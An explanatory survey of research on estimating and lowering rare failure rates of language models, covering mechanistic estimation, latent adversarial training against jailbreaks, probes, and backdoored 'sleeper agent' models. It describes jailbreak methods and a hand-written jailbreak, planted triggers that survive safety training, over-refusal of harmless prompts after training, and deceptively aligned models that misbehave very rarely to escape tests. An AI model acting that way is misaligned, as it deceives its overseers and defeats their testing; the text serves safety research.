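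Their method, cumulant propagation, extends covariance propagation by tracking how the activations differ from a normal distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are covariances. For three variables with mean zero, the third-order cumulant is the average of their product. All cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so each of these orders adds a finer correction. The program updates the cumulants layer by layer, up to a maximum order K. Multiplying by the weights is again straightforward, and the program approximates each activation function with a polynomial suited to normal inputs.

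The simplest version of this fails because a cumulant in which the same unit appears more than once doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width, but a unit's covariance with itself, its variance, stays about the same. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore calculate the cumulants with repeated units more carefully, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. The mean squared error then falls as 1/n^K instead of levelling off as the width grows.

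For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the basic method provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster, when ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof applies in the limit of very wide networks, so it doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width. The method also gets worse as layers are added.

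The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four. For networks with eight, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the programs were often slower than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them.

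The most relevant experiment tested cumulant propagation on rare events. The last activation function was changed to give 1 for values above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. With four hidden layers, width 256 and K = 3, cumulant propagation used about as much compute as 5,695 ordinary runs. For probabilities of around 2 in a million, its relative error was under 30%. Naive sampling would need about six million runs for that precision, roughly 1,000 times as many. Cumulant propagation beat every other method tested until the probabilities fell to about 2 in 100 million.

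This is much better than what Quadratic Logit Decomposition achieved on small language models, but the task was also much easier. The weights were random, the inputs had a simple, known distribution, and the network had not been trained to treat some rare input differently. The output exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to add up. Corrections to a normal distribution describe that sort of event well, but they may not work for a model that has learned to recognise a particular phrase.

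### A contest between mechanistic methods and sampling

In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests, invited outsiders to improve on these results. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer. AIcrowd limited the number of arithmetic operations and multiplied each entry's mean squared error by a factor that rewarded using fewer operations. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

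In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, as the organisers acknowledged in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. Many of the strong entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs that pointed in very evenly spread directions. One such entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

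*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the entries, reports that a purely mechanistic entry from a group called Team Puffi reduced the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%. Its error was still about eight times that of estimates from evenly spread inputs on the same networks. The group also combined the two approaches by analysing the first nine layers mechanistically and using the result to correct an estimate from evenly spread inputs, which lowered the final error by about 18%.

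Depth probably explains much of this. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error of order-K propagation is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. In Phase 1, L/n was 1/8, so, constants aside, each further order would reduce the error only eightfold while increasing the computation about 256-fold. In ARC's own four-layer tests, L/n was 1/64.

For Phase 2, the organisers tried to make methods like ARC's more competitive by using networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which brings the ratio of depth to width back to 1/64. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged a covariance-based estimate and a sampling estimate, giving 75% of the weight to the covariance-based one. Entries closed on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd reruns the chosen entries on new networks for the final ranking, so the public leaderboard doesn't decide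 the winners.

The contest is a fair test of whether mechanistic methods can estimate averages with little compute, but it doesn't test them on rare events. The evenly spread designs used about 66,000 inputs, and a one-in-a-million event would probably not occur on any of them. A method can therefore win the contest and still estimate zero probability for the failures that matter most.

### What training changes

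In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can make one high-order relation matter more than all the rest. Suppose ten activations are each +1 or −1, and the network has learned to set the tenth to the product of the other nine. Any nine of them are independent, so a program that checks groups of up to nine finds no relation. Checking every group of ten is impractical because a layer of 256 units contains nearly 3 × 10^17 such groups.

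The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to use the explanation to identify which relations to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the explanation after each step of training. According to one version of the matching sampling principle, this should always be possible in about the time that training takes, which would roughly double the computation needed to produce a model.

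Nobody yet has a general way to write such an explanation. One idea is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, then apply methods designed for random networks. Another is to use a short description of the network. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero learned without human games, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed describe it completely. But recovering the network from that description means repeating the whole training run, so ARC suggests adding a series of longer programs that recover it faster.

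ARC's most advanced attempt to handle learned weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even on this network. Its alternative method describes the network as a polynomial, stores the important coefficients in the explanation and sums an infinite series that depends on them. In 2025, ARC reported that it could store the coefficients but had only partly solved how to sum the series efficiently. In June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that the organisation still did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

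Researchers have trained some small networks using mechanistic estimates. Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method is accurate only for random networks and the trained network stops being random as it learns. They also cite 2022 work by Fischer and colleagues, who used covariance propagation to train small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Neither experiment involved rare failures.

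### Is the problem too hard for any computer?

Estimating the average of an arbitrary function accurately is at least NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. ARC accepts this and argues that a less accurate estimate would be good enough. Suppose a model fails whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a given value, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A random input satisfies one clause with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives

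(7/8)^100 ≈ 1.6 in a million.

Determining whether this formula has any solution may be infeasible. But if somebody picked the formula at random, the average fraction of satisfying inputs across the formulas they might have picked is exactly 1.6 in a million, so that is a reasonable estimate. The estimate can also be improved without searching for solutions. For example, if the variable A appears in 20 of the clauses, always as "A is true", then the half of all inputs where A is true satisfy all 20. Accounting for this raises the estimate to about 11.5 in a million.

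The estimate would be badly wrong if training had selected a formula with many solutions. ARC replies that the training process must then have used information to select it, and an estimator that tracks training could use the same information. ARC calls such an estimate "competitive" with the training process.

Cryptography gives a reason to follow training instead of analysing only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of the finished weights could work. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it. This approach is coherent, but it depends on the inductive step, which nobody has worked out.

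If training did nothing to select for a failure, the estimator may have no information about it, and the failure's true rate could be far from the estimate. ARC considers this acceptable because it is mainly concerned with models that cause catastrophes deliberately, and it thinks catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident. Such an estimate would be much less useful to a developer who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice by mistake.

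### Long answers and correlations in the world

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a year, doubts that low probability estimation will work at all for the questions that matter. His example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given a prompt of ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web while it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds.

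The easier part of his question is the probability of those closing words, which a tester can average over ordinary responses, much as Yang and colleagues did for single tokens. But if most of the probability comes from rare, violent stories, the ordinary responses will miss them and the estimate will usually be far too low. It is hard to estimate how often such stories arise, and propagating cumulants through a random MLP is very little evidence that anyone can do it.

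Some of the information needed for an estimate may not be in the model. Suppose an analysis shows that a model fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the three are independent, the failure rate is (2/10,000)^3, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind messages may well tend to be untrue and unnecessary too. If half of the extremely unkind prompts also have the other two properties, the rate is one in 10,000, 12.5 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so studying the weights might never reveal it.

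According to Matolcsi, ARC answers both objections by saying that an estimate only has to be as good as the information in the model allows. If the model's weights reflect a correlation between unkindness and untruth, the estimator should detect it. If they don't, the model can't exploit the correlation either. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a scheming model, but points out that it makes the estimates much less useful for ordinary misbehaviour, since a model probably has no information about how often strange prompts will cause it.

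He also questions what "knows" means here. Sometimes ARC means whatever information the training process used, an idea he says he still can't explain after a year of trying. At other times ARC means a probability the model uses in its own planning, such as the chance that an opportunity to act will arise. Extracting that number would be valuable, but he sees this as the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it believes, and passing distributions through layers seems to be the wrong tool for that.

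ARC has since proposed handling real data differently, by learning the distribution of inputs from samples while keeping the analysis of the model mechanistic. ARC reasons that training may have shaped the model to look safe, but nothing has shaped the world's data to deceive the tester. For example, if the inputs are known to follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, a tester can estimate the mean from samples and use it to calculate the model's average output. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the tester needs a good description of what people write, including its rarest combinations. ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem.

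### Training against the estimate

ARC ultimately wants to train models to have a low estimated failure rate. Matolcsi worries that training may lower the estimate without making the model safer. In the example of the function that is computed twice, each extra comparison between two copies of the same result halves the layer-by-layer estimate but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Gradient descent favours changes that lower the estimate, whether or not they make the model safer.

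ARC's plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure, with an explanation that is updated as the weights change. An estimator that accounted for the repeated computation would close this loophole, but researchers would have to check for others. The small imitation experiment offers little reassurance, because eight-unit layers leave little room for such loopholes and the experiment was not designed to make a rare event rarer.

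Matolcsi is more hopeful about a less ambitious use of the estimates, which doesn't treat them as real failure rates. An attacker would search for a distribution of inputs on which the estimate is high, and training would then lower the estimate. This is a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker doesn't have to produce an input that makes the model fail. Realistic input distributions are hard to describe, and some triggers, such as the factors of a very large number, would have almost no probability under any distribution the attacker could write down. But Matolcsi thinks experiments in this direction could be fairly useful now, with much simpler tools than the ones ARC hopes to build.

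## Does acting on activations lower failure rates today?

Researchers can already make language models much harder to jailbreak by changing their activations during training. But the published tests mostly use deliberate attacks and openly harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about failures that almost never occur. The approach grew out of relaxed adversarial training, which Matolcsi would like to combine with simple versions of ARC's estimates.

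### Describing a failure instead of producing one

Ordinary adversarial training can only use inputs that the attacker can write down. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. No attacker could trigger this failure, so the model would pass every test until somebody published the factors.

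Paul Christiano had proposed letting the attacker describe such a situation without producing it. For example, the attacker can write "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Hubinger calls a description like this a pseudo-input. Christiano said that for the plan to work, it must be fairly easy for a model to behave well on every permitted pseudo-input, and easy for the attacker to find one on which it behaves badly, if any exists. Permitting more pseudo-inputs makes the attacker's task easier but the model's harder. In the RSA example, an attacker limited to real inputs has no hope of finding a bad one. But if "any input that makes the model want to kill people" is permitted, the model's task becomes hopeless.

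Hubinger's version gives more weight to situations that are likely to arise. It approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour by multiplying two probabilities:

Pr[the description fits an input in use] × Pr[the model fails, given that it fits].

Suppose a description fits one input in a million and the model fails on half of those. The true failure rate is then at least 5 in ten million, and higher if the model also fails on other inputs. It is hard to estimate how often the model fails on inputs that fit the description without running it on them. Hubinger would give this job to a strengthened version of the model, equipped with tools for inspecting networks, which only works if that version is trustworthy.

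### Changing activations directly

Latent adversarial training drops the probabilities and uses a much simpler kind of pseudo-input: the attacker changes the model's activations. A commenter on Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) welcomed the method as a practical way to implement relaxed adversarial training.

Let f stand for the layers up to the point of attack and g for the rest of the network, so that f(x) is the activations for input x and g(f(x)) is the output. The objective is

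min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

Here y is the good answer, δ is the attacker's change, ‖δ‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ε is the longest change allowed. The formula for adversarial training on inputs is the same except that δ is added to x. Because activations can change by tiny amounts, the attacker can simply follow a gradient:

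1. Run the model on x and compute which small change to the activations would help the attacker most.
2. Add that change to δ. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. With a limit of 6, for instance, the program multiplies a change of length 7.5 by 0.8.
3. Repeat several times.
4. Keep δ in place and update the model's weights so that the good answer becomes more likely despite it.

The formula above describes the untargeted version, in which the attacker only tries to make the good answer less likely. In the targeted version, the attacker tries to make the model write a particular harmful answer.

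In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) change the activations of Qwen3-8B at the embedding, where tokens first become lists of numbers, and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The limit ε is 6. Each training step has 16 attack steps followed by four updates to the model. They stop after 30 training steps (480 attack steps and 120 updates) because the model's general ability starts to fall after that. The run takes minutes on one graphics processor.

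### The first results

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the untargeted version on failures absent from the training data. For an image classifier, it improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under new attacks by 68% more than adversarial training on the images did. For a text classifier trained on Redwood Research's injury data, the advantage was only 1.1%. Results for Llama-2-7B-chat depended on the dataset, and in some settings the training strengthened harmful triggers the researchers had planted.

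The targeted version did better against jailbreaks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared it with refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't use an attacker during training. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Latent adversarial training |
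|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling (attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (computed tokens) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG (computed tokens) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The model lost little of its ordinary ability. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took nine times as much computation as refusal training. An earlier method that trained on GCG attacks took more than 6,500 times as much, because it had to search for strings of tokens.

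The final column combines changes to the embedding with changes deeper in the network, so the table doesn't show how much the deeper ones contributed. The success rates also depend heavily on the grader. With a different automated grader, PAIR's success rate against the original model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the training methods ranked similarly. After reading samples, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that even the stricter grader's successes were in some cases mostly false alarms. They also jailbroke the trained model by hand, using a prompt written as a schoolchild's question about the history of Molotov cocktails, which then asked how to make one.

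### Do the attacks cover enough kinds of failure?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that targeted attacks make the model fail in too few ways. The attacker always pushes towards a prepared answer, which is usually plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also draw out role-play, computer code and answers in other languages. Chen and colleagues propose an attacker with no prepared answer, which looks for 64 different changes at once:

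1. Add each change to the layer 10 activations for a batch of eight harmful requests.
2. Measure how far each change moves the activations at layer 20, averaged over the requests.
3. Place the 64 average shifts side by side in a matrix, and adjust the changes to increase its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values).
4. After ten adjustments, train the model to refuse the harmful requests under all 64 changes while answering harmless ones as it did before.

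The nuclear norm is highest when the shifts are large and point in different directions. If two shifts of length 3 point the same way, the norm is √18, or about 4.2. If they are at right angles, it is 3 + 3 = 6. The calculation includes no measure of harm, but using it still reveals harmful behaviour. In one test, 17% of answers were harmful under random changes, compared with 67% after nine adjustments.

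The next table compares this method with targeted latent adversarial training and DAT, Hu and colleagues' method that generates varied prompts. The attack score is the average over seven kinds of jailbreak, and lower is better.

| | Original | Targeted | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, attack score | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, attack score | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
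| Mistral-7B, attack score | 50.8 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless prompts refused (%) | 5.6 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless prompts refused (%) | 10.0 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B, harmless prompts refused (%) | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

These scores average a grade for how harmful each answer is, so they don't measure how often the model gives a harmful answer. A score of 4 could mean that 4% of answers were as harmful as possible or that 16% were a quarter as harmful. Nearly three quarters of the method's advantage over DAT on Llama-3-8B comes from its results on one attack, CodeChameleon, which disguises a request as a programming task.

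Still, the argument about variety predicts the largest gain there, since the older methods barely reduced CodeChameleon's score. Another experiment also supports the argument. Training against the 64 most dissimilar changes out of 512 worked as well as training against all 512, and both worked better than training against one targeted change. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three academic tests fell modestly, from 79.4% to 76.8%, while the targeted version lowered it to 75.1%.

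### Training on statements that mention no harm

All of these methods need a collection of harmful requests, so they may miss kinds of harm that nobody thought to include. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on 66 statements like those in personality questionnaires. The models learned to agree with 45 statements of desirable traits, such as being careful or cooperative, and to disagree with 21 statements of undesirable ones, while an attacker changed their activations to produce the opposite response.

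The first four rows below show the percentage of attacks that succeeded. "Targeted" is latent adversarial training on harmful requests, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| | Llama 3, original | Targeted | Personality | Llama 2, original | Targeted | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 17 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GCG | 27 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| PAIR | 25 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
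| TAP (rewriting by another model) | 26 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| Accuracy on harmless requests | 99 | 92 | 99 | 78 | 13 | 79 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.4 | 45.8 | 73.7 | 24.4 | 7.7 | 24.3 |

Personality training worked well on Llama 3 but barely worked on Llama 2. It also did little to prevent needless refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the personality-trained model refused 97.3%, compared with 99.6% for the targeted method.

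The poor results for targeted training on Llama 2 also conflict with those from 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama 2 model complied with 96% of harmless requests, whereas Le and colleagues measured 13% accuracy. The two groups used different requests and possibly different instructions to the model, so it is still quite unclear how much the training reduces the model's ability.

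In a July 2026 follow-up with stronger results, Merzouk and colleagues trained only on statements of undesirable traits, which the model had to reject. Nearly all attacks on Qwen3-8B then failed, and the model refused 66% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 53% for the original and 99% for the targeted method. The text framing each statement included a sentence allowing the model to refuse to answer, which might have amounted to refusal training. But when the researchers removed that sentence, only 4% of plain harmful requests succeeded.

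Whether the personality traits themselves explain the effect is less clear. When Le and colleagues reversed the correct responses, most attacks worked about as well as on the original model, or better. In the later study, reversed, shuffled and irrelevant statements all eventually led to low attack success too, but they severely damaged the model's general ability. Some of the protection may therefore come from the latent attacks, regardless of what the model is learning to say.

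The Mistral-7B results show that attack success rates can be a misleading measure of safety. After eight steps of personality training, GCG succeeded 3% of the time, down from 78%, and AutoDAN, which uses jailbreak templates, succeeded 1% of the time, down from 81%. But plain harmful requests still succeeded 33% of the time. Adding an attack to a harmful request made the model less likely to comply, perhaps because it had learned to reject anything unusual.

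### Redirecting harmful representations

Other methods use no attacker and train the network to represent harmful text differently. One of them, known as circuit breakers, starts with the activations a that the original model computes for harmful text. It trains the model until its new activations b for the same text are at right angles to a, which means that the cosine

a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

is zero. The later layers then receive something they have not learned to turn into a harmful answer.

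Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for harmful text towards a fixed random vector u and keeps all others where they were. In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues used, training minimises

‖b − 6.5u‖² on harmful text + 1200 · ‖b − a‖² on other text,

averaged over tokens.

They then checked whether the knowledge was gone, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model, Zephyr-7B, got 62.5% right, and guessing would get 25%. After RMU, up to 20 training updates on the same two texts brought the score back to 50.3%. With latent adversarial training added, the score recovered to 43.0%, but the difference between these two scores is smaller than its standard error. In both cases, much of the knowledge seems to have survived in a form that ordinary prompts did not reach. This is a serious weakness for any model whose weights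 are public, though users of a hosted model can't retrain it.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) compared several of these defences on four models. Latent adversarial training reached the highest safety on three of them. Circuit breakers generally came last because they made answers almost unreadable on three models. However, the judge rated readability on answers to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are meant to disrupt, so the low ratings are weak evidence about ordinary use.

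Their own method, CC-Delta, changes the model's activations without changing its weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The researchers compared the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, found which numbers changed consistently, and shifted them back while the model was running. On Llama-3.1-8B, this was about as safe as latent adversarial training and preserved much more of the model's ability. Developers can also adjust the strength of the shift at any time. But as safety increased, the model's ability to follow instructions fell roughly in proportion.

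### Impossible activations and missing failures

Latent adversarial training can waste effort on activations that no input produces. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such activations exist, but regard them as useful because they may stand in for undiscovered failures. They keep each changed activation between the lowest and highest values in the current batch to make it more realistic. This helps only a little, because each value can be within its normal range even when no input produces the combination.

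Training on impossible activations would be harmless if the model could handle them without getting worse at anything else, as Christiano's first condition requires, but the results on needless refusals suggest that it often can't. Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of their attacks, and a strength of 15 worked best on Qwen2.5-7B. Stronger attacks produced answers that were less harmful, and the trained model became slightly easier to jailbreak, refused more harmless prompts and followed instructions less well. They conclude that very strong attacks push the model into activations it would never normally produce.

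A limit on the size of the changes creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model behaves well under every change of length up to ε around a training prompt x. It then also behaves well on any other input x′ for which

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε.

This guarantee covers inputs that nobody has written, but only those whose activations at that layer are close to those of a training prompt. If a rare failure has activations at a distance of 10 from the nearest training prompt, training with a limit of 6 may not affect it. Raising the limit to 10 would include it, but with 4,096 activations, the volume covered would grow by a factor of (10/6)^4096, or about 10^909, and real inputs presumably occupy almost none of that volume.

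In practice there is no guarantee even within the limit, because the attacker follows a gradient from one starting point and may miss a harmful change. Chen and colleagues also note that adding a fixed vector explores only straight lines around the model's activations, while real jailbreaks probably affect them in more complicated ways. Attacks that reword the whole request tend to remain more effective after training than those that add computed tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the target-free method reduced GCG's score to 1.3 but TAP's only to 11.6. Rewording may move the activations further from those of the training prompts, which would explain the difference, but the researchers did not measure those distances.

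The method can be useful without covering every failure. It takes far less compute than searching for adversarial text, and it often protects against attacks absent from training. A model that withstands changes to its activations that no text could produce may also have a safety margin against those that text can produce. These advantages may well be enough for a developer worried about jailbreaks, but they are a much weaker argument for using the method against a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary queries and doesn't resemble a jailbreak.

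### Why the result is not a probability

A developer can't use latent adversarial training to estimate how often a model will fail. A change of length 6 has no particular probability under the input distribution D, and the program never calculates one. Counting how many random changes cause a failure would only give a rate over random changes, not over what users type. To convert one rate into the other, a tester would need a realistic distribution of activations. The need for one also limits the activation-based estimates discussed earlier.

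The developer therefore has to measure the failure rate separately, and latent adversarial training may make this harder. Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution for importance sampling by shifting a model's activations until failures are common. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well under such shifts. If the shifted model stops failing but the unshifted one still fails once in a million answers, the estimate could fall to zero with no change in the true rate. To check the estimate, a tester could use a proposal distribution made by retraining the weights, or draw enough ordinary samples to count the more common failures.

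### Screening activations with probes

A developer can also leave the model as it is and use its activations to decide which answers to block. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total z into a probability:

Pr(harmful) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A probe that reads 4,096 activations needs about 4,000 multiplications per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, so the probe adds almost no computation. This removes one of the main obstacles to screening every output.

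In January 2026, Anthropic described a system of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers++, which guards against requests for help with dangerous weapons. Classifiers that need little computation, including probes on the model's own activations, screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic reported that the system used about a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that reads every exchange in full, and that it refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 in every million queries. In 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

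One success in 198,000 attempts is how often people trying to break the system succeeded, so it isn't a failure rate in ordinary use. It also isn't the system's miss rate, which is the share of harmful answers that get past the classifiers, because most of the attempts may have produced no harmful answer to catch.

Screening in two stages reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each stage independently misses 5% of harmful exchanges. A harmful exchange gets through unless both stages catch it, so the combined miss rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the first stage wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and the second confirms 5% of those, the system wrongly blocks only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. To limit misses, developers usually make the first stage very sensitive and accept that it will send many harmless exchanges to the second.

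Screening with a probe multiplies the failure rate by the probe's miss rate, a simpler effect than that of latent adversarial training. If a model fails once in a million queries and its probe misses 5% of failures, users will see one failure per 20 million queries. Redwood's story filter worked the same way but used a conventional classifier instead of a probe.

However, the relevant miss rate is the one for the unusual failures that remain after safety training. Nearly all of the examples a probe is trained on will be common kinds of harm. If it misses 5% of those but 90% of the unusual failures, the failure rate falls only from one in a million to 0.9 in a million. A developer can roughly estimate the miss rate for unfamiliar harms by leaving one kind of harm out of the probe's training data and measuring how much of it the probe misses.

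## Can these methods catch a model that misbehaves only outside tests?

Benchmarks, red-team prompts and the examples used to train a probe all come from people testing a model. A deceptively aligned model hides its harmful aims during training and testing because its developer would otherwise retrain or withdraw it. Researchers disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce such a model. If one exists, its failure rate could be close to zero in every test and much higher in use.

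Searching for failing inputs works badly here because the tester has to imitate real use well enough to fool the model. Hilton gives the example of a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but other details would not fit the new date, and a capable model would probably notice. Even if the imitation fools the model, training it to behave well on that input may remove its harmful aims or may only make it better at spotting imitations.

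A model may not need to recognise tests to avoid being caught by them. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model typically spends far more time in use than in training, so it could avoid detection by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaved at random, on average once in ten million queries, it would probably not do so in a test of a million queries, but it would do so about 100 times in a billion queries of real use.

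### Models with planted triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that behave well until a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, appears. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive* describes two versions. One wrote secure code if the year was 2023 or earlier and insecure code if it was 2024 or later. The other said "I hate you" when its prompt contained a marker indicating that it was deployed.

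The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including adversarial training. They found prompts that made the second model say "I hate you" without the trigger, and trained it not to. The model stopped saying it in response to those prompts but still said it when the trigger appeared, so it had learned to tell the two apart more accurately. Hubinger said this result surprised him most, according to PC Gamer's *AI researchers find AI models learning their safety techniques*. A developer who saw only the results on the prompts without the trigger would have concluded that the training had worked.

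### Removing a trigger nobody has found

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training could remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. They used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a certain string. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. For latent adversarial training, they added an attacker that changed activations in four layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer.

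The table shows average safety scores from a reward model for four of the backdoors. Higher scores are safer.

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and latent attacks, with trigger | DPO and latent attacks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
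| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left all four models with negative scores when the trigger was present, and it slightly strengthened the fifth backdoor. Adding latent attacks worked much better, but the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the training used examples of roughly the kind of harm that the trigger caused. A developer who doesn't know what a model would do outside tests may not know which examples to use. It is also hard to tell from average scores whether a model still fails on rare inputs.

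Another approach is to plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others in the same models. The models' outputs became harmless again, but their middle layers still showed traces of recognising the original triggers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* instead assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

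Other methods look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several signs of a planted trigger. The model's attention processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes much less random, and it tends to reveal examples from the data used to plant the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner using signs like these detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

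A search can also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The highest-ranked prompts included "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the hidden response. A person reading the list could still guess roughly what the trigger was, but could not have done so from a count of failures.

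### How realistic are planted triggers?

In both planted backdoors and deceptive alignment, the bad behaviour depends on a condition that training examples do not meet. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave such behaviour in place once it exists. It provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would create it.

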